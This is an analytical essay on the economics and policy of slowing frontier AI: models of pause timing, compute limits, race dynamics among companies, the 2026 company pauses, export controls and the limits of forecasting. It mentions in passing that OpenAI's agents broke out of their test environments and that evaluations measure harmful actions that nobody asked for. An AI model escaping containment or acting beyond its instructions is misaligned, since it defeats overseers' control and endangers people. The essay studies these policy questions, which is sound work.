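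The argument requires at least one dangerous technology to exist already, according to the later abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Otherwise a society could stop growing and be perfectly safe. When standing still is dangerous, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. The argument also requires that faster growth not add too much danger of its own. If doubling growth more than doubled the hazard at each level of wealth, the faster society would be worse off. Aschenbrenner's earlier version, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adds that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

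The most important condition for AI policy is that the acceleration must be "sector-neutral", meaning that protective technology speeds up as much as dangerous technology. A pause in training larger models while safety research continues slows only the dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strong against slowing all technology but much weaker against such a pause. The Kuznets curve also depends on wealth rising over decades, so it helps little if the dangerous period lasts 18 months.

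A government can shift research toward safety without delaying new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulated a developer that moves compute from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, while every new capability arrives on its original date. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, and customers lost 11.5% of the services they would have received during development. For the same loss to customers, rules that could also slow capability research reduced the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. Slowing becomes more useful when customers have already given up a lot of compute. A fair test of a slowdown should therefore compare it with the same safety effort without the slowdown.

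Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers other than AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the first superintelligence as a single step risk, one incurred at the transition itself, and points out that postponing it gives asteroids, wars and other new technologies more time to cause a catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a simple rule from a 2021 model by Binder, under which waiting is right as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly background hazard. If that chance is 60% and rises by one percentage point a year, it grows by about 1.7% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting is clearly right under this rule, and remains so until safety work is producing almost no further improvement.

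### Why slower can be safer

Gan turns the trade-off into a formula for the value of one more month before development continues:

value of a month = m × A − w.

Here m is the learning rate, the share of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes. A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of staying at the current model for a month. Waiting lowers the total risk when mA is greater than w. The formula assumes that after the pause the developer follows the path it would have followed anyway, but with more safety knowledge.

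At the start of Gan's scenario, when AI has just automated coding, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, so A is 1.386. The learning rate is 0.0861 and standing still adds only 0.00235 a month:

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

The first month of the pause removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. Each further month removes less, because less hazard remains, but the current model also becomes safer. Over twelve months, the pause itself adds about 0.018 to the hazard. The knowledge gained in that time multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The total hazard is then 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

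Gan fitted the learning rate to that 40%, so the useful result is how the value of a month's delay changes over time. It falls throughout development and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the hazard ahead is about 0.93, so a month of research lowers it by 0.08, but pausing for that month with a much more capable model adds just as much. A developer at that point would do better to finish than to wait, unless it could make the current model less dangerous by switching it off or restricting its use.

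The benefit of a pause also depends on how the developer uses its compute. If it moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, learning is 2.16 times as fast, the first month of the pause is worth 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If all the compute goes to customers, learning is half as fast as usual and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

### When a later pause is better

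Some people would rather delay a pause until researchers can learn the most from it, since today's models may be too weak to reveal how to expect much stronger models to fail. Gan accounts for this by assuming that safety research can become more productive as AI improves and that old findings can lose value as models change. He then compares starting dates for a twelve-month pause during which the compute for capability research goes to safety research instead.

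| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over to the final model | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

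Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only when both conditions are true, and even then by only about three percentage points. A later pause leaves the months before it unprotected, and the developer pauses with a more dangerous model. On these numbers, the lost knowledge matters more than the timing because it doubles the remaining risk.

### How much risk the benefits justify

All these calculations minimise the chance of catastrophe. A planner who also values AI's potential benefits might accept some risk. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

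Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption against an expected loss of 6%, so the planner should continue. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and the planner should stop.

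With logarithmic utility, where each 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner should stop after 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, the planner should stop after 4.5 years, with a risk of about 4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide when the hazard grows with consumption. Above a risk aversion of 1, the planner tolerates very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

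Jones's planner is a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare and values a life at what people would pay to keep it. Counting more future people doesn't change the calculation above, because each of them would gain from growth and be lost to extinction. Someone who thinks human extinction is worse than the sum of the lives lost would stop sooner. Bostrom notes that the planner accepts much more risk if AI also cures diseases, because the comparison is then between lives saved and lives lost.

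Bostrom's own calculation goes further in that direction. He considers only people who are alive today, most of whom will die within decades if nobody develops superintelligence. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, increases their expected lifespan if

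(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, the answers are far less extreme. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before the paper adds discounting or improvements in quality of life.

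| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal delay is longest when safety work makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is none, waiting doesn't lower the risk and people die in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a year of research roughly halves the risk. If the risk starts at 80%, Bostrom's planner would wait more than four years in that scenario, even though it gives no weight to future generations.

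By a rough comparison, people alive today would gain from the early months of a pause even if superintelligence could prevent every death at once, as long as safety research is anywhere near as productive as Gan assumes. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 5 million a month, which is 0.06% of the people alive. In Gan's scenario, the first month of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points. If the chance at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, and the hazards fell in proportion, the first month would still lower it by about 0.4 points.

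Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Those interests strengthen the case for waiting, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that, when future generations are counted, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely.

For many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This nearly reverses Gan's advice to pause early. The two disagree about how dangerous a finished system is before it is deployed. In Bostrom's model, people waiting for the launch face only ordinary mortality. In Gan's, pausing with the final model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, which means a 45%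 chance of catastrophe in the first month.

The late pause therefore depends on keeping a very capable system contained, which developers can't yet take for granted after the Hugging Face break-in. Until they can, the earlier pause looks safer. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### One or two years, or many

The same question now divides people who agree that AI should slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn a great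 deal from today's models about what works and what goes wrong. In Gan's terms, Amodei's claim is that the learning rate used to be close to zero and is now high.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI comes with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

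Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He supports many of Amodei's proposals but argues that making the risk very small would take *many years* of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insists on racing regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

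The group's preferred plan, *Plan A*, would pause frontier development for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan that goes beyond the pause, with a joint regulatory system with China and a year-by-year account that runs to 2040.

Amodei's measures would gain much less time than either side's argument calls for. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would add 3.5 to 5 months to the time until AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Even so, at Gan's fitted learning rate, a pause of that length at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 11 to 15 percentage points, from 75% to between 60% and 64%.

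Anthropic is also trying to learn faster. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Moving staff could matter more than the delay, because faster learning makes every later month more valuable.

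Neither side has shown that its estimate is right. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes developers can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They would prepare now and act only if automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Developers would then move resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

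### How much protection a month of research buys

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about China, but their dispute about the length of the delay is largely about the learning rate. The table applies Gan's formula to different learning rates. In every row, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, standing still adds 0.00235 a month to the risk before any learning, and the pause comes at the start.

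| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard that a month removes | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | Pause needed to reach a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the fitted value | 15.8% | 17% | 16 months |
| Fitted value | 8.3% | 40% | 2.8 years |
| Half | 4.2% | 57% | 6.3 years |
| A quarter | 2.1% | 67% | No pause is long enough |
| Zero | 0% | 76% | No pause is long enough |

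A pause of a year or two is enough to reduce the total risk to 10% if safety research is twice as productive as Gan's fitted value, but the pause must last more than six years if research is half as productive. A fourfold difference in productivity separates a position like Amodei's from one like Lifland's. A stricter target widens the gap between the required pauses. Even at the fitted value, a pause can't bring the total below 2.7%, because hazard accumulates while researchers are still learning. Lowering it further would require a larger share of compute for safety research or a safer model to use during the pause.

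Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard. Amodei's claim that today's models make safety research much more productive suggests the direction of change but not its size. Evaluators could freeze one model, test how often it takes seriously harmful actions that nobody asked for, and repeat the tests after safety researchers had worked on it for six months. If such actions fell from 100 in 10,000 runs to 60, the learning rate would be about 0.085 a month, close to Gan's value. But chance alone would leave a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.14, which covers both "a year or two" and "many years". With ten times as many runs, the interval would narrow to about 0.07 to 0.10.

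The main weakness is that misbehaviour in tests may be a poor guide to catastrophe, and more runs wouldn't fix that. The evaluators would also need to apply the same safety methods to the next, stronger model and see how much of the improvement remains, which they can't do while development is completely stopped. One solution is to freeze the leading model for the first six months, then allow one stronger model under tight containment and use its results to decide how long the slowdown should last.

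## How far policy can change the pace of AI

A slowdown, whether of one year or many, is an option only if governments can bring it about. In the running example, this depends on the policy effect b, which nobody has measured for a real AI policy. Researchers have instead modelled how compute drives progress, and METR has studied one company from the inside. There are also a few cases of a government restricting chips or a company pausing.

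### If progress follows compute

METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete with a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. Developers' research compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to the horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

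Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, which multiplies C. E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Because β is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E stayed fixed, the growth rate of A would fall towards zero. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

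Training compute and algorithms, the two things that lengthen the horizon, then both grow in proportion to research compute. Since the horizon and compute have each grown at a constant rate, the link between them must have been constant too:

growth of Y = c × growth of research compute.

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute, so plotting their horizons against compute on logarithmic scales should give rising lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers used the compute. The lines flattened a little at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

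They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones by more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the horizon doubles every 7 months and compute growth halves after 21 months, a milestone six doublings away takes 63 months instead of 42, a delay of 21 months. A milestone nine doublings away takes 105 months instead of 63, a delay of 42 months. A one-month horizon is a harder milestone at 80% reliability than at 50%, because the 80% horizon is shorter and needs more doublings to reach a month.

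The seven-year delay in this forecast comes from slower investment rather than policy, so it is not strong evidence for compute caps. If investment is going to slow anyway, a cap that allows the same growth adds no delay.

The model also assumes that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, not the supply of researchers. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which make those systems better researchers, and so on without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and say their model would stop working once such a feedback loop began.

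An appendix adds researchers to the model. Suppose labour and compute count equally in the search for algorithms, and algorithms contribute as much to growth as training compute does. If compute growth halves while the research workforce keeps growing at its old rate, the horizon grows 37.5% more slowly instead of 50%. If compute growth still halves but AI doubles the growth rate of the effective workforce, the slowdown is only 12.5%.

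### When AI does some of the research

AI may already be adding that much labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to findings quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

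Progress that doubles without faster growth in training compute is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' rule, unless compute for experiments grew much faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

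software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. When Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He concludes that this favours regulations that restrict research compute.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a restriction. Halving the compute for experiments would slow software progress by 27%. If AI then doubled the amount of research labour, progress would be 7% faster than before the restriction. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and a limit that halved both the compute for experiments and the AI labour would halve the pace of progress. A government would therefore do better to limit all the compute a company uses for research, including the chips that run its AI researchers.

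METR's evidence has large gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic faced no restrictions during the study, so the study shows how fast AI can improve with plenty of compute, but not how much a restriction would slow it.

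### What a limit on research buys

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how the arrival date depends on the share of compute that companies give to capability research. The setting is the one from his other papers: 18 months at full speed from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts, with half of all compute in capability research. If the share is x, the period lasts T months, where

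2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

Halving the share to 25% makes the right side 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586, so T is 22.1, a delay of only about four months. The delay is short partly because research speed grows with the square root of compute, so half the compute does about 71% as much research. Installed compute also doubles every six months however the companies use it, so a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each level.

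| Share of compute in capability research | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | None |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 12 months |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 37 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 51 months |

The last row shows the common rule that would be best for the companies jointly. At 0.06%, it is close to a halt, and the AI still arrives because total compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Pacing rules that leave companies a quarter of their compute for capability research shouldn't be expected to delay it by years.

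Policy could also limit the growth of compute. If compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, Gan's equations would give 22.5 months at the full 50% share. If compute stopped growing, they would give about 32 months. Combining that freeze with a 25% share would give about 45 months, a delay of 27 months, whereas the delays from each measure alone would total only 18. The measures reinforce each other because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't make up for a smaller share by waiting for more.

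Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, halving compute growth would turn 18 months into 36, a delay of 18 months compared with 4.5 in Gan's model. The delays differ partly because Gan assumes that AI makes research ten times as productive over the modeled period, however little compute there is. METR's findings make Gan's assumption look more realistic for the period after AI automates coding, while Whitfill and colleagues' rule has more support for the years up to 2025. A cap on compute growth may therefore delay AI more if it begins before AI does most of the research.

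### Why companies don't slow down on their own

Gan's main question is why companies race when they share the danger. Each of his three companies hopes to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. A company accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half), and κ measures how much a head start helps (0.075 per month). With three companies this comes to 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it would be r alone, or 0.25%.

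Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, rather than a third of the time. If all three slow down together, their odds don't change. The rest comes from each company counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

More competitors make the race faster. Two companies would put 11% of their compute into capability research and take almost 28 months, while four would put in 95% and take less than 15 months. Gan also cites two related models from 2026. In one, Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors find that splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In the other, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever only when the risk is low. Pacing is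 harder to sustain if each firm can hide its capabilities.

One company's restraint achieves little in Gan's model. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Applying the same rule to all three companies would lower that chance to 6%. One company's restraint affects the arrival date even less. At a 35% share, the rivals finish in about 20 months, so the company gives up nearly all of its research to delay the first advanced AI by two months.

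These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Gan's main inputs again come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and he chose κ so that racing companies would pick the 50% share he had assumed. The model is therefore not evidence that companies do race this fast. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best common rule allows 0.72% for research, which by his formula takes about 48 months instead of 69. If that chance is below about 11.8%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

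The model also holds each company's shares constant, fixes safety effort and ignores revenue from customers. A company that needs that revenue to buy chips might race less hard than the companies in Gan's model, or harder if better AI models bring in more customers. The finding that one company can do little on its own depends less on exact values, because the others can still reach the milestone without it.

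### What the White House Accord limits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
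2. an internal team that checks that the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent board members that supervises the other three layers.

The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. It doesn't limit compute, the share that goes to capability research or the timing of any model. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law later, but a law with the same four layers would still let each company set its own pace.

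The accord could even speed AI up. If the audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies in Gan's model would respond to the lower danger by putting the other 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, but by his formula the period would shorten from 18 months to about 16. Companies with customers to serve couldn't put all of the remainder into capability research. Still, the signatories never promised to delay AI, so it is risky to count on the accord for a delay.

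### Export controls and the Chinese lag

The longest-running attempt to slow AI development is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022 and became stricter a year later. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

If the controls had halved China's pace from the start of 2023, the gap would have grown by six months a year and averaged at least nine months over three years. So the controls probably did not cause a slowdown that large. But this is weak evidence of how far a lack of chips slows a developer, because Chinese companies can learn from American models and published research, and a follower can keep a steady distance behind the leader with far fewer chips than it would need to lead. Chinese companies had also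 stockpiled chips, and some restricted chips still reached Chinese data centres.

Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. China also subsidised its own chip industry during these years, partly in response. Even a good estimate of the controls' effect on China would not show their effect on AI as a whole, because Nvidia can sell other customers the chips it can't ship to China. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers while giving American ones more compute. The halt to shipments to four South-East Asian countries in November 2026 is too recent to have affected any finished model.

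### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press reported another in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and Tech Trenches' critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* describe Anthropic's measures.

| Company | What it held back | When | For how long |
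|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | About four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Announced by 25 September | Until it had more safeguards |
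| Anthropic | Main training of its next model | Moved from November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days per model |

None of these shows how much a pause slows AI, because they were too short for existing measurements to detect. If all progress at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks during the year that METR studied, the estimated speed-up would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.7, well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

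The companies also stopped only part of their work. Holding back Mythos kept it from most customers, but a company can keep developing its next model while it delays a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The 14-day rule also exempts work on alignment and security. Even if every company followed the rule, a 14-day wait would add less than a month if Lifland's estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days can be scaled down proportionally.

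The timing of OpenAI's pause also makes its effect hard to measure. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken out of their test environments, and might have slowed down anyway to repair its security. Comparing its progress before and after the pause would mix the effect of the pause with that of the incidents.

Outsiders can't check the comparison either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the work is ready to resume. The delay itself probably happened, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders could learn about b from the next pause only if the company gave its schedule and expected results to an outside evaluator before the pause began.

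### Stored-up compute

A common objection to pauses is that chips keep accumulating while research stands still, so progress is faster afterwards. Suppose companies stop capability research for the first twelve months and then return to the 50% share. By then they have four times as much compute, and under Gan's equations the remaining work takes about 11 months instead of 18. The twelve-month pause therefore delays the AI by only five months, to month 23, and society has to cope with the same advances in much less time.

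Whitfill and colleagues' model has a similar problem. In it, if compute returns to its old trend line after a restriction ends, algorithms return to theirs too, and half of the lost progress is recovered within months.

The debt that finances the chips also creates pressure to end the pause. In June 2026 Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom presented a plan to raise about $35 billion in debt for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argues that such deals make restraint harder because the lenders expect to be repaid from capacity that is in use.

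Pacing proposals can partly prevent a sudden catch-up by keeping a limit in force after research resumes. In the AI Futures Project's example of fixed shares, at most 5% of compute goes to capability research throughout. By Gan's formula, the research then takes about 33 months, a delay of 15 months, with no sudden release of unused capacity. The other chips serve customers or do safety research, so they still earn money for the lenders. Gan's learn-then-replay policy also prevents a sudden catch-up.

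Both answers fail if the government lifts the limit all at once. A government that doubts it can keep a limit for long should also restrict purchases of new chips. If the stock of compute doesn't grow during a twelve-month pause and then grows as before, the delay is the full twelve months.

### Rivals who keep going

Tech Times also raises the other standard objection, that rivals will carry on and leave the company that stopped worse off. Anthropic's experience with Mythos fits this. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back.

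Rivals don't necessarily speed up when one company slows down. In Gan's model, they slow down slightly if the prize is large compared with what every survivor receives, and speed up if it is small. For small acts of restraint, his baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two, so it doesn't show which response is more likely. The lone company's effort fails because its rivals were already close behind.

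In his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulating every American frontier company the most effective method because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative objects that such rules would protect large companies from new ones that can't afford to comply. That would harm competition, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail to slow AI. In Gan's model, fewer competitors means a slower race. A government could limit the harm by applying the rules only above a high compute threshold and by banning price agreements.

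American regulation doesn't bind Chinese developers, and the AI Futures Project estimates they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Whether they could move ahead after that depends on why they have stayed so close. If they rely on American models and research, an American slowdown would slow them too, and a limit could last well beyond a year before they caught up. If they are advancing independently, the gap would close by about a month for each month that American companies stood still. A government could watch the gap during the first few months of a binding limit and use what it learned to plan the rest of the slowdown.

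## Whether forecasts stay reliable once policy responds to them

If a government measures the effect of a limit in the first few months, the result may soon go out of date, because companies change their plans once they expect the limit to last. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that most of the models governments then used to compare policies did not account for this kind of change in behavior.

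### The Lucas critique

Lucas was writing about large statistical models of the economy, which were good at forecasting the next few quarters. Governments also used them to compare policies over many years. Economists estimated a model's fixed parameters, θ, from past data, then changed the policy, u, in the model to predict the effects. But θ summarises how people behave, which depends on the policies they expect. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government sets policy. A new rule changes θ, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

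Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The best estimates of its effect assumed that companies thought the credit was permanent. If they expect it to disappear next year, they bring their purchases forward. He calculated that a credit that is off for an average of five years and then on for one year could have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. He expected a somewhat smaller ratio with more realistic delays in investment, but the error would still be large.

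The same could happen with compute limits. If companies expect a limit to end within a year, they may postpone their largest training runs. If they expect it to last ten years, they may look for algorithms that need less compute, or build data centres abroad. Suppose the policy effect b is 1.5 during a one-year trial but 0.5 under a ten-year treaty. A government that relied on the trial's estimate would set restraint at 4/1.5, or about 2.67, and growth under the treaty would be 8.67 instead of the intended 6. But a permanent limit could also have a stronger effect than a trial if it persuaded investors to stop paying for new chips. So a trial is most informative when companies believe its terms will continue.

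Lucas thought forecasters could still evaluate a policy if the government announced it as a rule that people understood. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." He argued only that nobody can calculate the effects of decisions that follow no known pattern, not that fixed rules work better than case-by-case decisions. By this argument, a compute limit with a published trigger and end date is easier to evaluate than a series of improvised pauses.

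Even when the government announces its rule, companies that can foresee a change to it adapt beforehand, so data collected under the old rule already reflect the new one. According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's own method was vulnerable to his critique.

### What a trend in AI leaves out

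Many AI timelines extend a trend. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's August forecast uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

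The doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. No law restricted the company's compute then. If a compute limit lengthened the doubling time to eight months, the same calculation would give June 2029, but a government can't learn from the surveys whether a limit would have that effect.

The project also extrapolated from company revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. That is reasonable if development continues as before. But all three trends come from the same years, when development was unrestricted, so their agreement is little evidence of what would happen under a limit.

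Kokotajlo also checks his forecast against the scenario *AI 2027*. He estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lucas noticed that economic forecasters made similar corrections, adjusting their equations whenever recent errors ran in one direction. The corrections improved their short-term forecasts but didn't help predict the effect of a new policy.

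The project's full model is better suited to policy questions because it represents how compute and research labour produce better AI. But someone still has to enter the amounts of compute and labour into the model, and those amounts depend on how companies respond to the policy.

### When the right forecast looks wrong

Suppose the government in the running example knows that b is 1 but relies on a published forecast, F, for growth. It assumes that F describes growth without restraint, so it sets u = F − 6. Leaving out noise, growth is

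y = 10 − (F − 6) = 16 − F.

If the forecaster publishes 10, the government chooses restraint of 4 and growth is 6, which is on target, so her forecast appears to be wrong by 4. If she publishes 6 because she expects the government to succeed, it does nothing and growth is 10. The only forecast that comes true is 8. The government then applies restraint of 2, which leaves growth 2 above the target, for a loss of 4.

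A minister who judged forecasters by their accuracy would hire the one who published a forecast of 8, even though the forecast of 10 would have led to better policy.

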